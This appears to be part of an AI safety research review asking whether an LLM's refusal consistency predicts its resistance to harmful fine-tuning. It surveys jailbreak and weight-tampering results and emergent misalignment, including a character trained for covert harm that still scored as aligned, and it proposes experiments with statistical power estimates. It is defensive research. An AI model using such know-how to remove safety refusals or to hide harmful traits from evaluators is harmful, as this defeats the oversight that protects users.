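| Text features of the training data | Training data | Success of jailbreaks after fine-tuning | 1 in the main analysis | Datasets |

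A score can rank questions perfectly within each model but be useless for comparing models. Suppose one fine-tuned model answers three questions harmfully 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, and another does so 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time. A score can put the questions in the right order for both models without showing that the second is much worse.

### Random changes to the weights

The only rival that compares models comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, who introduced the idea of a safety basin. Their score, VISAGE, measures how safe a model stays when they add random noise to its weights. If S(α) is the ASR, in percent, at noise level α, then

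VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] for α between −0.5 and 0.5,

leaving out any point where S(α) is 100. At α = 0.5, the noise in each layer is half as large as the layer's own weights. The researchers tested 80 harmful requests at about 20 noise levels in each of three random directions, which comes to about 4,800 answers per model and no training.

VISAGE measures the basin's average depth because its formula leaves out points where the model has failed completely. Two models that refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside them would both score 100, even if one basin were twice as wide as the other. Width may matter more than depth for how much fine-tuning an attack needs, since the attack has to move the weights out of the basin. Peng and colleagues suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

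VISAGE scores correctly ranked two models by their attack success rates (ASRs) after harmful fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a score of 85.3 and Vicuna-7B a score of 73.3. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, Llama's ASRs were 85.2, 90.2 and 95.4 percent, and Vicuna's were 89.2, 94.0 and 96.7 percent. The models' ASRs before fine-tuning, 0.2 percent for Llama and 2.5 percent for Vicuna, would have given the same ranking. With only two models, a random ranking would also be right half the time.

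The score also depends on the system prompt. Among five models, Mistral-7B v0.1 scored lowest when each used its default system prompt (74.1) but highest when all five used Llama 2's (85.7). With no system prompt, its score fell to 20.8. Someone who downloads a model can remove the system prompt, so the score without one may be the most relevant to open-weight models.

Another limitation is that a random direction in weight space is, as Peng and colleagues note, almost at right angles to the path that fine-tuning takes. A model could therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still break after a small change in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) later gave a formal definition of the safety basin that also uses random directions.

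*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used VISAGE to measure the damage after fine-tuning. Scores for fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 21.1 with ordinary LoRA to 56.1 with the paper's own defense. No later study appears to have tested whether VISAGE predicts the damage across many models.

### The first training step

A tester who knows the training data can calculate where the first step of fine-tuning would push the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this for Qwen2.5-14B. Each test question came with one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. The misalignment margin is

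M = log π(misaligned answer) − log π(aligned answer),

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The forecast for each question is

R = ∇M · u,

where ∇M shows how M changes with each weight, and u is the direction in which the first training step would move the weights. If R is positive, the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and, separately, on the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 groups of test prompts, R correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin moved, and the relationship held from step 20 to step 375.

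However, R mostly predicted how easily each margin moves regardless of the training data. The values of R for the two kinds of code had a correlation of 0.99, and a first step on harmless chat pushed the margins toward misalignment slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. R also did not predict misalignment in the model's actual answers. R was slightly higher for insecure code than for the teaching version, but 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the teaching version.

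Margins might also move more easily in some models than in others. If so, the average of R over a fixed set of questions could measure a model's fragility. Nadaf tested only one model, so this remains a conjecture. The raw values of R also grow with the number of weights being trained, so comparing models would require correcting for this.

### Distance from the training data

Emergent misalignment may be strongest on questions that resemble the harmful training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with the distance

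1 − cos(a, c).

Here a is the model's internal activation at the end of a test prompt, and c is its average activation over the training prompts. The researchers measured both before harmful fine-tuning. They used 822 prompts from real users and 12 combinations of model and dataset, drawn from six models and four harmful datasets.

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern comes from the training. The pattern did not appear when Li and colleagues prompted models to play an evil character.

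The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If the correlations are between these averages, the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of 0.72 between averages of 20 would correspond to only about 0.22 between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also reported results for whichever layer gave the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

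Distance did not predict how the harmfulness of the answers would change when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens to them, which was the task closest to a consistency test. A direction in the model's activations predicted the change reasonably well, but the researchers needed harmfulness scores from models they had already fine-tuned to find that direction. A developer would therefore have to run an attack before making the forecast.

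The same is true of a method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). They measured how strongly each test question activated the original model along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict the fine-tuned model's alignment score on that question. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues used averages, but this regression makes predictions for individual questions, so the original model's activations contain information about which questions the damage will affect.

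Both studies also show that the damage depends on the attack. When Li and colleagues put the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice written as code, misalignment rates fell by 52.5 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the model learned the harmful data better. A model that looks resistant after a fixed number of training steps may therefore just be learning the data slowly, and resistance to one dataset may not extend to the same content in another format.

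### Scores for the training data

Other predictors rank the data rather than the questions. Wang and colleagues, who tracked how harmless fine-tuning moves Qwen3-8B out of its safety basin, also developed a risk score for individual training examples. They first train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on safety data, to find a dangerous direction and a safe direction in the weights. The risk of an example z is

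risk(z) = Σ over weight matrices m of (u_m · d_m − u_m · s_m),

where u_m is the change that one training step on z would make to matrix m, d_m is the dangerous direction and s_m is the safe one, all scaled to length 1. An example is risky if it pushes the weights more toward the harmful copy than toward the safe one.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on three models and two datasets of harmless examples, and report that it transfers between model families and sizes. A company that offers fine-tuning could therefore use one model's scores to filter data for another. But if the same examples are risky for every model, their scores provide little information about which model is most fragile.

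In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for simpler predictors in the text of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each version with three jailbreak methods. The average attack success rate was 18.8 percent for the original model, 20.0 to 21.7 percent after training on the four harmless datasets, and 42.5 and 61.7 percent after training on the two harmful ones. The rate was higher after training on datasets with longer answers and more toxic text, with rank correlations of about 0.7.

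The reported p values of about 0.001 overstate the evidence for these correlations. Those values match a sample of 18 (six datasets times three jailbreak methods), but each text feature has only six different values, one per dataset. With a sample of six, a correlation of 0.71 has a p value above 0.1. Much of the correlation may also come from the gap between the two harmful datasets and the rest. Pandey and colleagues therefore have little evidence that text features can separate one harmless dataset from another.

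None of these data scores helps a developer who is about to publish a model's weights, because the attacker will choose the data. The developer needs to know how the model will respond to many possible datasets, including ones that don't exist yet.

### Do prompt attacks and weight attacks succeed on the same models?

A consistency score is measured only with prompts, so it can predict damage from fine-tuning only if models that are vulnerable to prompts also tend to be vulnerable to weight changes. Che and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, but they studied the reverse question of whether attacks on the weights and activations could predict vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

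To test this, they fitted regressions that predicted the success of the worst prompt attack on a model from the success of other attacks. They held out all the models made with one unlearning method at a time, so each forecast was for a kind of model the regression had not been fitted to. With four predictors, the reported fit was 0.83 when tampering attacks were included and 0.77 when they were not. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve forecasts of the average prompt attack. The claim about consistency requires predicting damage from fine-tuning from prompt attacks, and none of the regressions did this.

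Across the 65 unlearned models, the success rates of different prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The success rates of tampering attacks generally correlated less strongly, both with those of prompt attacks and with one another. The 65 models are far from independent, since 64 of them are checkpoints from eight training runs, eight from each run.

A comparison of the unlearning methods shows that prompt attacks can be badly misleading. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best version on the hazardous biology test. The original model scored 70 percent, and guessing gives 25 percent.

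| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is about −0.2, so the methods that held up best against prompt attacks were no better against tampering. The correlation hardly changes when gradient difference and TAR, the methods that left the models barely fluent, are excluded. Eight methods are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but four of the five methods that kept accuracy at or below 32 percent under prompt attacks lost most of their protection under tampering.

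Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, did not help either. Tampering raised the RMU model's accuracy by 31 points without this training and by 32 points with it. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests had the same problem. Che and colleagues' eight refusal-tuned models included one that reroutes activations on harmful requests, one trained with latent adversarial training and one trained to refuse even after a harmful opening. On all eight, fine-tuning was at least as effective as the best of the five main prompt attacks. Robustness to prompts and robustness to fine-tuning may still be linked. In the comparison of PATCHER with four other training methods, the versions that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to resist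 fine-tuning better. But a defense can clearly improve one kind of robustness without improving the other, so a score based on prompts is most likely to fail as a predictor on models trained to withstand prompt attacks.

### What a prompt-only score could add

The main advantage of a consistency score is that an outside tester could measure it through an online service, without access to the model's weights, its internal activations or the data an attacker might use. This would suit an auditor, or a customer choosing between models that companies let users fine-tune.

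The disadvantage of a consistency score is that it is less directly related to the attack than the other two measurements, because it doesn't involve changing the weights. The first-step forecast uses the change that the harmful data would make to the weights, and VISAGE uses weight changes in random directions.

A developer already has the weights, so it matters less that a consistency test doesn't need them, and the test may not save computation either. In Che and colleagues' experiments, each fine-tuning attack took at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes, while the automated prompt attacks took between 630 and 25,600 forward passes. The passes differ in size, so these counts only roughly indicate the computation used. Still, a consistency test with thousands of answers could take more computation than a small fine-tuning attack, which measures resistance directly. A small attack is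 also an imperfect predictor, because LoRA and full fine-tuning differed more in which models they broke than prompt attacks and activation attacks did.

A consistency score is useful to a developer only if it reveals weaknesses that the refusal rate and a small attack miss. Dependence on the system prompt may be one such weakness. Mistral-7B v0.1 seemed fairly safe with its default system prompt but lost most of its VISAGE score without one. A consistency test that included an empty system prompt would probably have revealed this dependence without any change to the weights. Peng and colleagues did not fine-tune that model on harmful data, so it is unknown whether the dependence would also have made its safety easier to break through fine-tuning.

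## What experiment would test the claim?

Testing the claim takes two studies. The first would compare many released models to see whether more consistent ones take more fine-tuning to make harmful. It would need about 30 to 50 independent models, far more than existing studies cover. The second would train one base model to be more consistent and test whether this increases the amount of fine-tuning needed to make it harmful. No published proposal appears to relate a consistency score to this amount across models, so the designs below combine existing methods.

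### Published proposals

*On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 research agenda by the forum writer Eggsyntax, proposes measuring "trait stickiness", the compute needed to fine-tune a model until it loses or acquires a trait. When the trait lost is refusal of harmful requests, this is the compute needed for a harmful fine-tuning attack, which makes it the closest proposal to measuring that quantity. The agenda's working hypothesis is that the traits hardest to remove are central to the model's identity. But it compares traits rather than models and doesn't use a consistency score.

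In *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) call a persona stable if the model keeps the same propensities in unfamiliar contexts. They separately ask how little fine-tuning is enough to change the behavior a model tends to settle into, but they do not suggest using one to predict the other. *A list of research directions in character training*, a 2026 post from the research group Aether, proposes new tests of how coherent a trained character is. One would check whether a model's choices between values are transitive, e.g. whether a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above comfort also puts honesty above comfort.

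The clearest statement of a testable link comes from Oliver Daniels, who suggested in a comment on *Context Awareness*, the experiment with 11 trained characters, that character training "hardens" a persona, so that inducing a different one takes more training steps. Another reader suspected that any additional fine-tuning has this effect. Birardi, one of the researchers, replied that they were considering three controls: a constitution with no moral content, LoRA training on diverse data unrelated to any constitution, and ordinary safety training with similar compute. These would test whether character training makes a model more resistant, but not whether a consistency score can predict resistance.

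### Comparing released models

Researchers would first choose models that refuse most harmful requests, from as many families as possible. They would measure each model's consistency across wordings, personas and contexts, and publish the scores before running any fine-tuning attacks. The consistency prompts should not appear in the attack data or the later harmfulness test, because shared prompts alone could create a correlation. The prompts should also include requests that the models only sometimes refuse, since otherwise ceiling effects would hide differences in consistency.

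*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* leaves open which contexts to include, and its results varied widely with the choice of system prompt. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing contexts at random from a large collection of real system prompts.

Internal activations might provide a more sensitive score than the models' decisions. The same study trained a simple classifier to predict from Llama-2-13B's activations, just before it answered, whether a jailbreak would succeed. Across six system-prompt conditions, the average position of the activations along the classifier's direction correlated at 0.94 with the attack success rate (ASR). On a different collection of prompts, the correlation was 0.61. Such a score could separate two models that refuse equally often but by different margins. However, these results come from one model, and positions along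 a direction in one model are not directly comparable with those in another.

The next step is to attack each model at several strengths, with several random seeds at each strength, and record the weakest attack that pushes the model's average harmfulness past the threshold. Using several strengths avoids saturation, where a strong attack breaks every model. A fixed learning rate could suit some models better than others, so the researchers should spend the same effort tuning the attack on each one. This tuning takes a lot of compute. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials for each of 168 pairs of model and fine-tuning attack, or 6,720 in total, so this experiment might have to use only one or two kinds of attack.

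An attack should count only if the model stays capable, as in *TamperBench*. In that study, when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, its scores on tests of conversation, coding, mathematics and instruction following fell by that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. A single capability test is therefore a reasonable but imperfect check.

### Analyzing attack cost

Survival analysis can include models that withstand every attack. In a common version, the Cox model, the risk of breaking at attack strength t is

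h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx).

h(t) is the rate at which models that are still safe at strength t break as the attack gets slightly stronger, h₀(t) is that rate for a model of average consistency, and x is how many standard deviations a model's consistency is above the average. If β is −0.69, exp(β) is about 0.5, so the rate for a model one standard deviation more consistent than another is half as high at every strength. If a model is safe at one strength and broken at the next strength tested, the analysis should treat the strength needed to break it as lying somewhere between the two.

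For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the required number of independent models that break is approximately

7.85 / [β² · (1 − R²)],

where R² is the share of the variation in consistency that other variables in the analysis explain. Detecting a halving of the risk takes about 17 broken models if R² is 0 and about 33 if it is 0.5.

The comparison needs at least six controls:

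| Control | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ASR | Share of harmful requests answered before the attack, across all contexts | A model that starts near the threshold needs less fine-tuning to pass it |
| Size | Number of parameters | Small models may be worse both at playing personas and at giving harmful answers |
| Family | Developer and model series | Shared data and training methods can affect both consistency and attack cost |
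| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | A model can be consistent by refusing anything that sounds dangerous |
| Templated refusal | Share of refusals that start with the same words | A stock opening may be consistent but easy to overwrite |
| Prefill robustness | Share of requests still refused after a harmful opening | Refusal may depend only on the first few tokens |

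The starting ASR measures only refusal. A study of emergent misalignment would also need to test the model's values before the attack, and the usual questions may not be sensitive enough. In *Context Awareness*, the character trained to cause covert harm scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment on 80 answers before any harmful fine-tuning.

The correlational version of the claim requires only one of these controls, excluding models that start out unsafe. The predictive version requires the others too, because it concerns what the score adds to other information. Researchers should compare forecasts with and without the score, leaving out one model family at a time and measuring the errors on that family. Both forecasts should include rival predictors, such as the result of a small attack. Controls can also hide a real effect. For instance, if consistency training protects a model by improving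 its prefill robustness, controlling for prefill robustness would make consistency look useless.

### How many models are enough?

A simple correlation shows how large the comparison has to be. With n independent models, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level if it is larger than

t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With 7 models, the number in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness*, t is 2.57 and the correlation must exceed 0.75. With 21 models, the number in *TamperBench*, it must exceed 0.43.

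The number of models needed to detect a true correlation ρ with 80 percent power is approximately

n = 3 + [2.80 / artanh(ρ)]²,

where artanh(ρ) = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]. For ρ = 0.5, this gives 29 models. The table shows the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and one of 0.39, for different numbers of models.

| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting 0.5 | Chance of detecting 0.39 |
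|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 20% | 13% |
| 21 | 0.43 | 64% | 41% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 80% | 55% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 96% | 80% |

A high correlation can mean little in a small sample. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two Qwen models on four datasets each and compared the change in S, which measures how much a model's answers differ between personas, with the drop in the model's alignment score. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.96. With four points, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.90, in either direction, one time in ten. Costa and Vicente present the correlations only as a summary of the trend. The correlations also use the change in S after fine-tuning, so they don't test whether consistency beforehand predicts robustness.

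A study that finds no correlation needs just as many models to be informative. If the measured correlation is 0 among 21 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.43 to 0.43, so a useful relationship is still possible. The study would need at least 44 models to exclude a true correlation of 0.3.

Testing the predictive version of the claim may require even more models. If consistency has a correlation of only 0.3 with the effort needed for a fine-tuning attack, after controlling for five other variables, detecting that correlation takes about 90 models.

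### Models from the same family

All these numbers assume independent models, but models from one family share data, training methods and often weights. If each family has m models, n models provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1) · a · b]

independent ones, where a is the correlation in consistency between two models of the same family and b is their correlation in attack cost.

Nearly all the variation in Costa and colleagues' robustness score was between families, so a, the between-family share of variation in robustness, could be around 0.9. If b, the same share for behavioral consistency, is 0.5, then 30 models from six families of five provide about as much information as 11 independent models, and the smallest statistically significant correlation rises from 0.36 to about 0.60. Adding more models from the same six families could not raise the effective number of independent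 models above about 13, so a study should add families instead.

The researchers could also compare models only within the same family, which would remove differences between developers. But if consistency hardly varies within families, this comparison will show little about whether consistency predicts robustness.

### Measurement error

Random errors in measuring consistency weaken the correlation just as errors in measuring resistance do. With both kinds of error, the expected value is

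measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of consistency × reliability of attack cost).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation between two scores is 0.6 and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the expected measured correlation is 0.6 × √0.42, or about 0.39. Detecting it takes 50 models, compared with about 20 if both scores were measured perfectly. In a study of 21 models, a measured correlation of 0.39 would not be statistically significant.

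These reliabilities are assumptions, but 0.6 for attack cost is plausible. In *TamperBench*, increases in harmfulness on StrongREJECT correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests. The tests measure partly different things, so these figures are only a rough guide. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) cautions that comparisons of ASR between models can be unreliable and that automatic judges of harm have limitations.

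Researchers can estimate the reliability of a consistency score by splitting the prompts into two halves and scoring every model on each. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the reliability of the full test is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.54 implies a reliability of 0.70. For the robustness measure, they can repeat the attack with different seeds. If one run has a reliability of 0.6, the average of five has a reliability of 0.88. The expected correlation in the example then rises from 0.39 to 0.47, and the experiment needs 33 models instead of 50. This requires 165 attacks at each strength instead of 50, but extra runs are easier to get than extra model families.

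Repeating attacks corrects only random error. If the judge consistently overrates one family's answers, for example, every run will contain the same error.

### Training versions of one model

A correlation among released models cannot test the causal version of the claim, so the researchers would also train several versions of one base model with the same number of examples and training steps:

- A consistent version learns to respond in the same way to a request under many wordings, personas and contexts. The methods in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* are one way to do this.
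- An inconsistent version learns from examples in which refusal depends on the context.
- A neutral version learns from diverse harmless data, which tests whether any additional training makes a model harder to change.

Mixing answers written in the voices of different characters could produce the inconsistent version. Warncke and colleagues suggest studying how such mixtures affect a model. A reader of their suggestions expected a model to learn the characters separately and switch between them, which is the kind of inconsistency this experiment requires.

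The consistent and inconsistent versions should have the same overall refusal rate, or the experiment will only compare a safer model with a less safe one. For example, one version could refuse 80 of 100 difficult requests and answer the other 20, however they are worded. The other could refuse each of the 100 requests under 80 percent of its wordings. Both refuse 80 percent of the time, but two randomly chosen wordings of the same request get the same decision 100 percent of the time from the first version and 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²) from the second.

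This matching fails on requests that the models almost always refuse. At a refusal rate of 99 percent, average agreement cannot fall below about 98 percent, so the two versions could hardly differ in consistency. The researchers would have to match the versions on difficult requests and check separately that they refuse plainly harmful ones equally often.

The versions must also match in capability and prefill robustness, and preferably in their values. *Side Effects of Character Training* tests models trained on one constitution against the other constitutions, because fine-tuning can have unintended effects. A similar check could show whether the consistent version had also become kinder or more cautious, which might explain any increase in the amount of fine-tuning needed to make it harmful.

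Another check is to fine-tune every version on a new harmless task. If the consistent version also learns that task more slowly, it is harder to change in general, and its greater robustness to harmful fine-tuning may have little to do with safety. Such a model would also be less useful to customers who want to adapt it.

The experiment could vary consistency by degrees instead of comparing only two extremes. Birardi suggests keeping a trait fixed while varying how diverse the training questions are. For example, one version could be trained on 1,000 different situations and another on 100 situations with ten examples each. If refusals became more consistent and the attack became harder with each increase in diversity, this would be better evidence than a single difference between two versions. The attack should use topics absent from every version's training data, because more diverse questions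 are more likely to overlap with the attack data.

Each version needs several independently trained copies, because testing one copy many times doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Suppose two versions differ in the amount of fine-tuning an attack needs by one standard deviation of the variation between runs. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 17 copies per version, while detecting a difference of two standard deviations takes about 6. Researchers should then repeat the experiment on a base model from another family, because training a sarcastic character had opposite effects on Qwen and Llama.

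The experiment should apply the same attack to the complete weights of every copy. *Context Awareness* kept the character training in a frozen LoRA adapter and trained a second adapter on harmful data. Merging the first adapter into the weights before the attack would be closer to what happens when someone downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it.

### What the results would mean

The table shows what different combinations of results would imply for the three versions of the claim. "Close to zero" means the confidence interval excludes any correlation large enough to matter. A wider interval would leave the question unresolved.

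| Correlation among released models | Attack cost of the more consistent version | Correlational version | Causal version | Predictive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, and the score improves forecasts for new families | Higher | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Positive, and the score improves forecasts for new families | No different | Supported | False for the training methods tested | Supported |
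| Positive, but the score does not improve forecasts | No different | Supported | False for the training methods tested | Not supported |
| Close to zero | Higher | Refuted | Supported for the training methods tested | Not supported |
| Close to zero | No different | Refuted | False for the training methods tested | Not supported |
| Negative | Lower | Refuted, with the relationship reversed | Refuted, with the effect reversed | High consistency may be a warning sign, if it improves forecasts |

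The researchers should fill in this table separately for loss of refusal and for emergent misalignment.

If the correlation were close to zero but consistency training still made the attack harder, released models might be consistent for reasons that offer no protection, such as stock refusals. A developer could then use consistency training as a defense, but a consistency score would not help them choose between models.

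A negative correlation might arise only because the sample includes a few models that already answer every harmful request. These models are perfectly consistent, but an attacker needs no fine-tuning to make them comply.

If the correlation stayed negative without those models, at least two explanations would be worth testing. If the cause is the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, versions with more ordinary safety training should take less harmful fine-tuning to break, even when they are equally consistent. If the cause is instead a single point of failure, a consistent model's refusals should fail at about the same attack strength for every kind of harmful request, while a less consistent model's should fail at different strengths.
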